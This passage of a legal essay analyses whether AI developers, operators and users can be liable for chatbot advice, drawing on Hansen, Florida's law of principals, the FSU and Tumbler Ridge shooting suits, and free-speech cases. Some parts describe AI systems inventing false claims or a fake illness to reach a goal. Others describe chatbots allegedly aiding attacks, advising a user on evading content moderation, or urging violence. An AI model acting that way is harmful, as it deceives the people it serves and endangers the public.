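| AI system | Cannot be charged | Cannot be charged | Cannot be charged | Cannot be charged |
| User | No crime in asking | Civil violation if she stays | Guilty if she knowingly files it | Victim of fraud; civil violation if she stays |
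| Operator | Not guilty | Not guilty without purpose | Not guilty without criminal intent | Guilty of fraud; guilty under clause (iv) if he wanted her to stay |
| Developer | Not guilty | Not guilty without purpose | Not guilty without criminal intent | Not guilty unless it joined the scheme |
| Main uncertainty | Why the operator chose the wording | Operators that want clients to stay | Whether she knew it was false | Whether wanting her fees means wanting her stay |

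Answer (a) tells her that staying past Friday is unlawful, that officials seldom pursue short overstays, and that an overstay could make it harder to get another visa. A lawyer could give the same explanation. An accurate statement can still be encouragement if the speaker chooses it to bring about an unlawful stay. The result might therefore change if the travel agency had told the chatbot to mention only the low risk of enforcement because the agency wanted customers to miss their flights home and book more hotel nights.

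Answer (b) would be solicitation if a person gave it to make her stay. Here the chatbot made the recommendation, and neither company wanted her to follow it. The outcome is less certain if the operator is an immigration adviser who instructs the chatbot to recommend staying whenever a client may qualify for lawful status. The adviser wants those clients to stay, and would need the same as-applied defence as a lawyer who gives that advice in person.

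For answer (c), suppose she is healthy and asks for a letter telling the immigration agency that she is too ill to travel. If she signs and sends it, she commits the federal crime of knowingly and wilfully making a materially false statement to a government agency. The chatbot's role is roughly that of John Freeman, who drafted a false tax return for Lonnie Prather, but Freeman knew what he was drafting and meant it to be filed.

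The chatbot might instead invent the illness after she asks for an ordinary extension letter. If she sends the letter without noticing, the agency receives a false document, but neither she nor anyone at either company has knowingly made a false statement, so no one has the state of mind that the crime requires. If she noticed something odd and deliberately avoided reading further, a prosecutor might argue wilful blindness.

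Answer (d) is the easiest case for fraud, because the fraudster lied to get the woman's money. Clause (iv) is harder because, like Hansen, he may have wanted only the fees, and an instruction to keep clients paying shows no more than that. An instruction to tell every client with an expiring visa that she is safe to stay would be much better evidence that he intended clients to stay unlawfully, and it would be in writing. He could still object that he had never heard of this woman and so did not intend her to stay. A court might answer that he intended the same unlawful act by every client who asked, but *Hansen* does not decide whether that intent is specific enough.

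The developer of the model in answer (d) is in the same position as the companies in *Taamneh* as long as it treats the fraudster like any other customer. If the woman complained and the developer left his account open, it would know about the scheme, but that is probably still not enough for liability. Its position would be worse if it then helped him rewrite the instructions so that the chatbot would keep giving the advice.

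The chatbot might also give the illegal advice without being instructed to. In the negotiation experiment, Gervais and Nay found that agents with only a broad goal invented false claims to reach it. A chatbot whose goal is to keep clients paying might likewise work out that clients who leave the country tend to cancel, and start telling clients to overstay. The fraudster would have wanted the payments without knowing how the chatbot secured them, so he would not have intended the overstays. But if he read the conversations and left the instructions unchanged because the advice was working, a jury could infer that he had adopted the overstays as part of his plan.

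## The Florida State University shooting and other pending cases

On 21 April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI over answers that ChatGPT gave to a man accused of a mass shooting. The investigation is the first prominent attempt to treat a chatbot's advice as aiding a crime, and it raises, in a real case, the question of whose purpose counts. *Hansen* does not control the outcome, because Florida courts interpret Florida's criminal statutes, but the state's law on helping criminals also depends on intent.

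### The shooting and the cases that followed

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University (FSU) in Tallahassee and wounded five or six others, depending on the account. Phoenix Ikner, a student there, has pleaded not guilty to two counts of first-degree murder and several of attempted murder. Prosecutors intend to seek the death penalty, according to *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI* (Schneider, 2026).

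Ikner's conversations with ChatGPT began in March 2024 and ended minutes before the shooting. The Florida Phoenix, a news site, reviewed 13,000 of the messages, Orlando Weekly reported. Prosecutors say Ikner asked what type of gun and ammunition to use and when he would find more people on campus, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*. Authorities also say ChatGPT told him what kind of attack attracts more media attention, Martin reported in *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*.

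The shooting led to civil suits as well as the criminal investigation. OpenAI also faces suits over a February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and Google faces one over its Gemini chatbot.

| Case | Main claim or charge | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Florida's prosecution of Ikner | Murder and attempted murder | In April 2026, trial set for 19 October |
| Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI | Possible aiding of murder | Opened 21 April 2026; no charge reported by early December |
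| Florida's civil suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman | Deceptive practices and public nuisance | Injunction requested 28 September 2026 |
| FSU victims' suits against OpenAI, federal court in Florida | Negligence and defective design | OpenAI sought dismissal of three suits by late October 2026 |
| Tumbler Ridge suits against OpenAI, federal court in California | Negligence and aiding and abetting | Ruling on sealed chats, 3 December 2026; fuller text of a motion to dismiss released 7 December |
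| Suit against Google over Gemini | Wrongful death | Filed March 2026 |

### Florida's law of principals

Uthmeier relies on Florida's law of principals, which treats some helpers as if they had committed the crime themselves. A person who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime can be a principal if someone commits or attempts it, according to *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026). A person who helped a murderer could therefore be convicted of murder without being at the scene.

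The statute, section 777.011, does not mention a state of mind, but Florida courts require intent. The state's standard jury instruction requires that the defendant had "a conscious intent that the criminal act be done" and did or said something that was meant to encourage, assist or advise the perpetrator, and did so. In *Staten v. State* (1988), the Florida Supreme Court held that a helper must intend the crime to be committed and do something to assist it. Florida's appeals courts have held that knowing about a crime is not enough.

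This is close to facilitation as *Hansen* defines it. In both, the verbs are broad enough to cover an innocent adviser, but the intent requirement excludes him. Although "counsels" describes a chatbot's advice better than "encourages or induces" does, the word would help Florida prosecutors little, because they would still have to prove that someone intended the shooting.

If prosecutors proved intent, the First Amendment would probably not be an obstacle. Murder is a serious crime separate from the advice, so the "mismatch" argument about civil immigration violations would not arise. Speech intended to bring about a particular murder is also a much clearer example of speech integral to a crime than advice to overstay a visa. If prosecutors proved only knowledge, they would need a different statute and an argument like the Fourth Circuit's in *Arthur*, which does not bind Florida's courts.

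### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI's spokeswoman, Kate Waters, called the shooting a tragedy and denied that ChatGPT was responsible. She said the chatbot had given factual answers using information found widely in public sources and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity". The company contacted the police after the shooting to share information about the suspect's account.

If ChatGPT did not encourage the shooting, its answers were not solicitation. But Florida's rule also covers assistance, and a factual answer can assist a crime, as when someone gives a burglar the correct code for an alarm. The accuracy of ChatGPT's answers is therefore not a defence by itself.

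A better, though incomplete, argument is that the information was publicly available. *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (Reason, 2026), a commentary opposed to the victims' litigation, calls it "silly" to imagine that Ikner could not have carried out the shooting without ChatGPT, because a basic internet search would have told him the same things. That may well be true, but the test under Florida's instruction is whether the defendant's words assisted the crime, not whether the crime would have been impossible without them. A getaway driver is guilty even if the robbers could have escaped another way. The argument is stronger against new restrictions on chatbots, since a ban on such answers would affect many lawful users and might stop few killers.

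Waters's statement also depends on a disputed description of the messages. Uthmeier accused ChatGPT of giving specific tactical advice on weapons, timing and location, according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026). A reply made up entirely of public facts can still be tactical advice if it selects and arranges them for a user's plan. A court would have to look at what Ikner had revealed before each answer and whether ChatGPT offered suggestions he had not asked for.

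### Whether a person would face a murder charge

When he announced the investigation, Uthmeier said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," a view he attributed to prosecutors who had reviewed the chat logs. The comparison is hard to assess because it depends on what the hypothetical person knew and wanted.

If Ikner had asked strangers his questions, a gun-shop assistant might have told him which ammunition fitted a gun, a student might have told him when the student union was busy, and a criminologist might have discussed why some shootings receive more coverage than others. None of them would be guilty, because none would have known about the plan or wanted it to succeed.

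Now suppose that one friend had answered all the questions. Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba was killed in the shooting, alleges in her federal *Complaint* (2026) that the conversations together "would have led any thinking human to conclude" that Ikner was planning imminent harm. If she is right, that friend would have known what he was helping with. Prosecutors might well charge him, and a jury could infer intent from his decision to keep answering. Justice Kagan reasoned similarly in *Rosemond* about people who actively take part in a crime they know about. *Lauria* also left room for knowledge to be enough when the crime is very serious, although that was a California decision.

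The friend would still have a defence if he had misunderstood. The messages ran for thirteen months and also covered politics and religion, so the alarming ones may have been scattered among many ordinary ones. He might have thought Ikner was morbidly curious or boasting. The case against him would be much stronger if he had urged Ikner on when Ikner hesitated, suggested improvements without being asked, or told him to keep the plan secret. Uthmeier's claim is therefore plausible as a prediction about charges, but prosecutors would need more than a list of the friend's answers to convict him.

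Even if the friend were guilty, OpenAI would not necessarily be. The friend read and understood the questions, wrote the answers and had his own reasons for helping. OpenAI's software generated its answers, and nobody has shown that an employee read them before the shooting. Joshi herself complains that the company failed to build a product that would alert a human to such a plan, so on her account the people who could have formed an intent never learned of the danger.

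Uthmeier acknowledged that he was in "uncharted territory" and said he would look at "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what". He said people should be held accountable if they knew that such events might happen and still chose profit. Knowing that some user might commit violence, and accepting that risk, is at most recklessness, and failing to do what one should have done may be only negligence. A charge such as manslaughter by culpable negligence would therefore fit these descriptions better than a charge of helping to commit first-degree murder. For a manslaughter charge, however, prosecutors would have to show that OpenAI's conduct, and not only Ikner's decision, caused the deaths.

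Prosecutors appear to be looking for evidence of this kind. They subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials from March 2024 to April 2026 on users' threats and on reporting possible crimes to the police, along with organisation charts and a list of employees who worked on ChatGPT. These records could show who decided how the company would respond to dangerous conversations. They might reveal that managers had rejected a safeguard because it was expensive, but this would show only indifference to violence, as with the answering service in *Lauria*. To prove purpose, prosecutors would need much more unusual evidence, such as an instruction to help users who were planning attacks.

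Uthmeier also said in September that he would seek new criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes, according to WFSU News' *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026). The proposal suggests he doubts whether existing law is enough.

### The state's civil suit

On 1 June 2026 Uthmeier's office sued several OpenAI companies and Altman in a state court in Highlands County. The suit is separate from the criminal investigation and does not require proof that anyone wanted a shooting. The Florida Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI in its *Complaint* (2026) of breaking the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act by promoting ChatGPT as safe and reliable when it was neither. It also calls ChatGPT a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms the public at large.

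Much of the evidence for the deception claim is advertising. The state cites Altman's description of one version of ChatGPT as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", and posts advertising the product to parents as safe for teenagers. These advertisements may have misled customers, but they are not evidence of a criminal purpose. They promoted ChatGPT for running farms, planning meals and managing health, which suggests that OpenAI wanted a large market of ordinary users.

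The state uses the language of criminal law when it alleges that, because of OpenAI's misrepresentations and its "careless introduction" of ChatGPT, mass shooters "have been aided and abetted in deadly rampages". The sentence does not identify who aided them. If it was OpenAI, carelessness would not be enough, because nobody can aid and abet a murder by accident under Florida's law of principals. The phrase describes harm but does not add a criminal accusation to the suit.

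The state pleaded only Florida law and expressly disclaimed any federal claim. The case still went to federal court, but a judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

On 28 September Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction. *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* (Kveglis, 2026) reports that he wants OpenAI to stop developing new models until it adds further safety measures. The request is part of the June suit, not the criminal investigation, according to *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026). The civil case could reach further than a murder prosecution, because a conviction would punish OpenAI for one set of conversations, while the injunction would stop work on products that no one has used yet.

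### The victims' suits

Joshi filed her suit against Ikner and a group of OpenAI companies on 10 May 2026. Three other people have also sued in federal court. One is Reese Gourley, a survivor of the shooting whose suit names more than a dozen affiliated companies, according to *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026). Askins and Mall each filed a *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* that names Altman personally.

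Joshi describes ChatGPT's conversations as "co-conspiring" with Ikner, and accuses OpenAI of intentional, malicious and reckless conduct. But her detailed allegations are about failures: that ChatGPT either "defectively failed to connect the dots" or was never designed to recognise the threat. She also alleges that in 2024 people inside the company warned that a new model, GPT-4o, was sycophantic and manipulative, and that OpenAI released it anyway. A conspirator must understand the plan and agree to it, so a chatbot that missed the plan is better described as a defective product. Her case is therefore stronger in negligence and product liability than it would be in criminal law.

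OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suits. In one motion it argued that it could not have known about Ikner's plan and had no legal obligation to alert anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It has also argued that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Whether ChatGPT is a product matters because a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product without intending harm. Judge Conway let product claims over an app's design proceed in *Garcia*, but her ruling does not bind the judge in these cases.

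Joshi also expected OpenAI to raise Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act as a defence. The law protects internet companies from liability for information that someone else provided, such as a user's post on a social network. She argues that it doesn't cover ChatGPT's answers, because OpenAI is at least partly responsible for creating them. OpenAI could also raise Section 230 against a Florida prosecution, because the law makes an exception for federal criminal law but has no equivalent exception for state crimes.

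The more Joshi treats the answers as OpenAI's own, the easier it is for OpenAI to call them its speech and claim First Amendment protection. By mid-October she had told the court that OpenAI could not rely on the First Amendment, Law360 reported. Claiming the answers as its own speech would also weaken any defence OpenAI based on Section 230.

Law360's brief accounts of the motions do not mention *Hansen* or the exception for speech integral to a crime, so it is unclear whether either side has relied on them. *Hansen* would help Joshi only if she could show that someone at OpenAI intended the shooting, but her failure to show this would not by itself give OpenAI a defence. Joshi's better argument is probably that she is suing over a product's design and lack of warnings, and that the First Amendment does not excuse a company from taking ordinary care in designing what it sells.

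### What OpenAI allegedly knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, eighteen-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, then killed five students and an educational assistant at a secondary school before shooting herself dead. Seven families' suits against OpenAI were already before a federal court in California when 30 more plaintiffs sued in September (Chiang, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*, 2026). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the new suits on OpenAI's departure from a mediation process (Winnipeg Free Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province has since sued OpenAI too.

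The Tumbler Ridge victims and their families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). Unlike the FSU plaintiffs, they allege that OpenAI's employees knew about the shooter before the attack. The News International's *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from Tumbler Ridge shooting victims* (2026) reports that staff flagged her account eight months beforehand. The Wall Street Journal reported that employees had considered calling the police. British Columbia alleges that the company's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to do so, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

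OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 but did not notify the police. Van Rootselaar later opened another account, and OpenAI told the Canadian authorities that she had evaded detection. Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised her on how to avoid OpenAI's content moderation and how to make a gun.

The allegations come closer to proving knowledge than anything known about the FSU case, since employees had connected a particular person with violence. They may still fall short of proving knowledge of the crime, because descriptions of gun violence do not necessarily reveal a plan to attack a certain school, and an employee worried enough to suggest calling the police may still be unsure. If ChatGPT gave the important help through the second account, the plaintiffs may also need to show that someone knew who was using it. Otherwise they would have to combine what employees knew about the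 first account with what the software did for the second. Courts have been cautious about combining even the knowledge of several employees, and this would combine employees' knowledge with the actions of software.

The ban is strong evidence that OpenAI did not have the purpose of helping her commit a crime, because a company with that purpose does not normally cut the customer off. Not telling the police is different from helping her, and failing to act does not usually make someone an accomplice unless the law required him to act. Because these are civil claims, the plaintiffs may not have to prove purpose, as with the claim against Google in *Garcia*. But negligence fits their facts better, because their main complaint is that OpenAI saw a danger and did too little about it.

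A negligence claim requires a duty, and OpenAI denies that it had one. A psychotherapist may have to warn others when a patient seriously threatens an easily identifiable person. OpenAI argues that this special duty does not apply to chatbot developers. That argument has some force because a therapist knows the patient and has been trained to judge how serious a threat is, but it is weaker once trained staff have reviewed an account and some of them have recommended calling the police.

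OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss in September, according to Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026). A less heavily redacted filing, released on 7 December, gave more detail about the conversations. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and had recommended professional help more than 500 times. It accused the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. The plaintiffs claim that updates in autumn 2025 made it easier for her to obtain violent material. OpenAI replied that she had complained about the new version and then used ChatGPT over 90 per cent less, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (凤凰网, 2026).

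The refusals are further evidence that OpenAI did not want to help her. They are a weaker defense against a negligence claim, because 1,800 refusals also mean the software repeatedly classed her requests as ones it should not answer. The total does not show how many dangerous requests the software answered, or whether those answers mattered to the attack.

On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep the conversations sealed and set their release for 8 December, according to *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026). Tactical advice and guidance on making weapons will stay secret, as the plaintiffs had asked. Those passages are probably the most important evidence of assistance, so the public will be able to learn more about what OpenAI could have known than about how much ChatGPT helped.

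### The suit against Google

In the Florida and Tumbler Ridge cases, the user apparently brought the idea of violence to the chatbot. In a suit filed against Google in March 2026 over a Florida man's suicide, by contrast, the plaintiffs allege that Gemini pushed him to "stage a mass casualty attack near the Miami International Airport". Google replied that it designs Gemini not to encourage real-world violence, and that the chatbot had referred the man to a crisis hotline many times.

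If a person had urged him to attack a particular place and had meant it, that would be solicitation under *Hansen*'s definition, whether or not he went through with it. The allegation therefore includes encouragement, which OpenAI says is missing from the FSU case, but it doesn't identify a person who wanted the attack. Unless a court attributed that purpose to Gemini itself or found it in somebody at Google, even an explicit call to violence would lack the intent required for solicitation.

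## Laws that punish harmful advice without requiring purpose

To punish a company for words like those Gemini allegedly used, a legislature would probably need a law that does not require purpose. *Hansen* does not forbid such a law, and the Supreme Court has accepted weaker mental states for punishing speech in two other cases, knowledge in one about terrorist groups and recklessness in one about threats.

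### Knowledge: advice to terrorist groups

The Humanitarian Law Project, an American human-rights organisation, wanted to teach members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. The PKK sought an independent Kurdish state in south-eastern Turkey, and the United States had designated it a foreign terrorist organisation. Federal law makes it a crime to "knowingly" give such a group "material support". The statute's definition of that term, which the Supreme Court considered in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), covers training and "expert advice or assistance" as well as money and weapons, but exempts medicine and religious materials.

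The organisation argued that a supporter should be guilty only if he intended to further terrorism, but the Court disagreed, six to three. Gurulé (2010), in *U.S. Supreme Court*, reprints the footnotes that explain part of the majority's reasoning. Congress had specified what the supporter must know, namely that the group was a designated terrorist organisation or engaged in terrorism. Justice Breyer, in dissent, would have required the supporter to know or intend that his help would assist the group's unlawful acts. The majority replied that Congress had used similar wording in two related statutes but left it out of this one. A lawyer could therefore go to prison for teaching the PKK peaceful methods, even if she hoped her lessons would end the fighting.

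The majority accepted that the law restricted speech for its content and upheld it because of the government's interest in national security. It reasoned that help with a group's peaceful work frees resources for violence and makes the group look more legitimate. It declined to consider whether the lessons were speech integral to a crime, because the government had briefly suggested that argument, based on *Giboney*, but had not developed it. In 2026, Justice Gorsuch described the test in *Holder* as strict scrutiny, the hardest First Amendment test. *Holder* therefore shows that a law on advice can pass that test without a purpose requirement.

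The material-support law as written could apply to an AI company. Prosecutors could argue that a chatbot subscription is a "service" and that the chatbot's answers are "expert advice". If employees learned that an account belonged to the PKK and kept it open, the company might be guilty even if nobody there wanted an attack. But prosecutors would have to prove that somebody at the company knew who the customer was.

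*Holder* is harder to extend to advice about ordinary crimes. The government publishes its list of terrorist organisations, so a speaker can find out in advance whom she may not help, but there is no such list of people planning burglaries. The Court also deferred to Congress and the executive on foreign threats, and did not suggest that Congress could ban the same help to domestic groups. The Investigative Project on Terrorism's *Supreme Court Upholds Material Support Law* notes that Chief Justice Roberts left open whether other uses of the law against speech would be valid. The nearest equivalent for ordinary crime is probably a statute like the one in *Arthur*, which requires the teacher to know what a particular student plans to do and so does not need a published list.

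### Recklessness: threats

Four days after *Hansen*, the Court decided *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). Billy Counterman had sent Facebook messages to the singer Coles Whalen for years, opening new accounts whenever she blocked him. Some messages mentioned seeing her in person, and others suggested that she should die. She cancelled performances, began carrying a gun and eventually left Colorado. A jury convicted him of stalking under an objective test, which asked how a reasonable person would understand the messages, regardless of what he understood.

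The Court threw out the conviction 7–2. According to Howe, in *Justices throw out Colorado man's stalking conviction in First Amendment dispute*, Justice Kagan held that the state must show at least recklessness. A speaker is reckless if he is aware that others could regard his words as threatening violence and "delivers them anyway". Kagan presented the rule as a compromise between an objective test, which might deter people from saying harmless things, and a purpose test, which would leave too many frightening messages unpunished.

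Barrett dissented because she thought even recklessness was too much to require. In her view, neither the value of a threat nor the injury it causes depends on what the speaker intended. Her dissent is a reason not to read the "no social value" sentence she had published four days earlier in *Hansen* as meaning that speech is punishable only when the speaker has a bad purpose.

A state might cite *Counterman* to defend a law on reckless AI advice, but the messages in that case hurt Whalen as soon as she read them, while advice about a burglary harms nobody until someone acts on it. Kagan also distinguished threats from incitement, which still requires intent because it is often close to political protest. Much advice about breaking the law is closer to incitement than to a threat. But Kagan's reason for protecting incitement more strongly has less force for instructions on disabling a particular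 alarm, which have little political content.

Recklessness would also mean something different when applied to a company. Counterman wrote each message himself and could have stopped writing to a woman who had blocked him. Against a chatbot company, prosecutors would usually have to show that it disregarded a general risk of dangerous answers, which every developer knows about. Recklessness also requires the risk to be unjustified, so a jury would have to weigh the product's benefits to millions of people against one terrible result, and a developer could hardly predict the verdict.

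### A professional's advice in *Chiles v. Salazar*

*Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) limits how far a legislature can regulate advice by calling it professional conduct. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor in Colorado, offers only talk therapy. State law barred her from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity but allowed her to support the minor's "identity exploration" or gender transition. A counsellor who broke the law could face a fine, probation or the loss of her licence.

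The Court held in *Chiles*, by eight votes to one, that the lower courts had reviewed Colorado's law too leniently. Gorsuch wrote that licensed professionals have much the same free-speech rights as everyone else, and that a state cannot turn words into conduct by calling them a "treatment". The law restricted Chiles's speech and also favoured one point of view over another, which is even harder for a government to justify. The Court sent the case back without striking the law down.

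Colorado's law also shows that purpose alone does not make advice punishable. It covered therapy that "attempts" to change a client's orientation or identity, so it targeted counsellors who pursued a particular result. The law still faced close scrutiny, partly because that result was lawful.

Suppose a state let chatbots urge undocumented users to leave the country but punished any answer that suggested staying. A company could call this viewpoint discrimination, as Chiles did. The state could reply that staying without legal status is unlawful, whereas Chiles's clients could lawfully do everything she discussed with them. But without a purpose requirement, the law would also cover a chatbot that accurately explained how some people obtain lawful status by remaining. The state would then struggle to argue that all the speech it had banned was part of an unlawful act.

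A neutral rule would have a better chance of being upheld. Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, wrote separately that a law that regulates the content of health advice without taking sides would raise "a different and more difficult question". A ban on chatbots calculating doses of certain drugs might be an example, because it would apply whatever the chatbot recommended. Justice Jackson, the only dissenter, argued that states have long regulated medical care and do not lose that power when the care consists of words. Gorsuch answered that, when psychiatrists still classed homosexuality as a disorder, Colorado's reasoning would have let a state forbid counsellors to affirm their gay clients.

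Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026) predicts that the decision will affect other laws that regulate medical practice. The decision is less of a threat to malpractice suits. Colorado had compared its law to those suits, and Gorsuch replied that a malpractice plaintiff must prove an injury that the professional caused by breaching a duty of care. He thought such requirements may leave enough "breathing room" for protected speech. Malpractice plaintiffs do not have to prove that the doctor intended harm, so this reasoning may also help other civil claims that require proof of carelessness and injury.

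### Civil claims over harmful advice

Malpractice law covers professionals, so people who blame a chatbot for an injury usually rely on ordinary negligence or product liability. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026) cites a tracker that counts nearly 100 liability suits against AI developers. In one, a Florida pastor blames ChatGPT's medical advice for a blood clot in his lungs.

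| Claim | What the plaintiff must show | State of mind | Likely free-speech objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A duty of care, a breach and a resulting injury | Carelessness | A duty to check every answer would discourage lawful ones |
| Defective product | A defect that caused an injury | Often none | The supposed defect is what the words said |
| Failure to warn users | A danger that the company should have disclosed | Usually carelessness | Weak if the warning is factual |
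| Failure to alert police or a victim | A duty to act on a user's threat | What the company knew or should have known | Weaker, because the claim concerns the company's silence; privacy is the larger concern |

The First Amendment applies to these claims because a court that awards damages is using the power of the state. The Supreme Court established this in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), when it reversed a $500,000 award to an Alabama official over errors in a newspaper advertisement. The Court feared that large awards would make speakers avoid true statements too.

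### Mushrooms, games and strangers

*Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) is the leading case on harmful instructions in books. In 1988 two people picked and ate mushrooms they believed were safe because of *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. Both became so ill that they needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher for selling a defective product and for failing to check the book.

The Ninth Circuit rejected both claims. It reasoned that a book's paper and binding may be a product, but the ideas in it are not. A reader injured by a defective binding could sue over the defect, but extending product liability to injuries from following the text would make every publisher guarantee the safety of its ideas. The court also refused to impose a duty on publishers to investigate the accuracy of what they publish.

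Other courts reasoned similarly about entertainment. Sheila Watters sued the maker of *Dungeons & Dragons* after her son, a devoted player, killed himself. The Sixth Circuit ruled against her because the alleged harm came from the game's stories, not a physical defect. A California court protected Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution" from a similar claim. More recently, a family sued Netflix over a series that depicted a teenager's suicide, and tried to avoid these precedents by blaming the recommendation algorithm. The court rejected that argument because "[w]ithout the content, there would be no claim."

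Tone, who works for FIRE, would apply these cases to most chatbot answers. For conversations, he also compares a chatbot's advice to a stranger's. In *Yania v. Bigan* (1959), a coal operator taunted a visitor into jumping into a trench full of water, where the man drowned. Pennsylvania's highest court held that the operator was not liable for the taunts, because an adult can decide for himself whether to listen.

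A chatbot company arguably differs from a publisher like Putnam because it supplies the system that composes the answer. Putnam had neither written nor edited the mushroom book, so the suit concerned a duty to check another person's work. A conversation with a chatbot may also reveal facts that no publisher could know, such as the user's age, illness or plan to hurt someone. Tone accepts that courts treat informed collaboration differently from general information. A stranger who helps plan the robbery of a particular bank, and suggests where to hide the money, is in a much worse legal position than one who explains how robberies happen.

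Tone objects that the developer still cannot foresee what each user will do. He also thinks that merely failing to prevent misuse is not aiding and abetting, as the Supreme Court held in *Taamneh*. Both points are strong against claims that a company helped a criminal, but weaker against an ordinary negligence claim, which can rest on a careless omission if the company had a duty to act. Repeated warnings about the same kind of dangerous answer would make further harm easier to foresee.

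The *Winter* court left open the possibility of claims about software. The Ninth Circuit accepted other courts' treatment of aeronautical charts as products because pilots use charts as technical tools, much like a compass. It suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might be similar. A chatbot that miscalculates a patient's dose resembles a faulty chart, especially if the company sells it for that task, while one that summarises arguments for and against a diet is closer to the mushroom book.

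Advertising may also weaken the comparison with a stranger. Tone quotes the law professor Jane Bambauer, who expects courts to treat general online information as "buyer beware" unless the speaker gives some kind of warranty. Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, observes that AI companies promote their systems as fairly reliable and point to high scores on bar exams. He makes this point about libel, but it is also relevant to advice, because a company that tells people to trust its answers has a weaker argument that they should have known better.

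Volokh also explains that a private person libeled by a chatbot could sue for negligence, arguing that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, as in a suit over a badly designed machine. The same reasoning could apply to a chatbot that keeps telling users lethal doses. The court would examine the company's design choice, and a jury would not have to guess what anyone wanted.

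In *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, Lyons (2026) doubts that design claims avoid the free-speech problem. He thinks the *Garcia* suit, which blamed a chatbot's design for a boy's suicide, was really about what the chatbot said to the boy. He would therefore apply strict scrutiny to such claims, and expects most of them to fail. He would be more lenient towards laws on privacy, disclosure and age checks, which do not depend on the message.

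Lyons is right that relabeling a claim cannot change the source of the injury. But some design claims can succeed without the court judging the ideas in a chatbot's answer. A parent who complains that an app never checked her son's age asks for a safeguard that would apply whatever the chatbot said, but a plaintiff who seeks damages because a chatbot defended suicide asks the court to punish an opinion. Courts may need to separate these claims even when they appear in one complaint.

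### Section 230

Section 230 would stop many of these claims if a chatbot's answer counted as information from somebody else. Volokh argues that it does not, because a chatbot composes its own sentences. Joshi makes the same argument in her suit against OpenAI. A company could reply that the model learned its language from other people's writing, but Volokh answers that human authors also arrange words they learned from others. The defence would be stronger if a chatbot copied a passage exactly from a website. Even then, the exception for federal criminal law would allow a prosecution under clause (iv) or the material-support statute. Courts have generally refused to extend that exception to private lawsuits based on federal crimes.

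### Florida's proposal for corporate crimes

On 8 September 2026 Uthmeier set out his plan for new criminal penalties for AI companies. The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) reports that liability could extend to businesses that own, control or distribute a system, or that have practical control over its design, training, deployment or safety settings. A convicted company might have to pay fines, compensate victims and accept a court-appointed monitor, and might also have to suspend business in Florida.

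Uthmeier's office did not specify what a company would have to know or intend. He had not yet drafted a bill, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026). In discussing his office's inquiry into company executives, he asked "What intentionality was there?" and how much they knew about the crimes. Those questions suggest that he regards state of mind as relevant, but it is unclear from them what his bill would require. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* reports that legislators will not consider a bill until the regular session in March unless someone calls a special session.

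Whether the bill is constitutional depends mostly on the missing mental state. If the bill required purpose, it would add new penalties but cover few companies that Florida's law of principals does not already reach. If it required knowledge of a particular user's plan, it would cover a company whose employees read about a planned attack and let the chatbot keep helping. Florida could defend that version with the reasoning in *Arthur*, although a court might prefer Judge Gregory's dissent.

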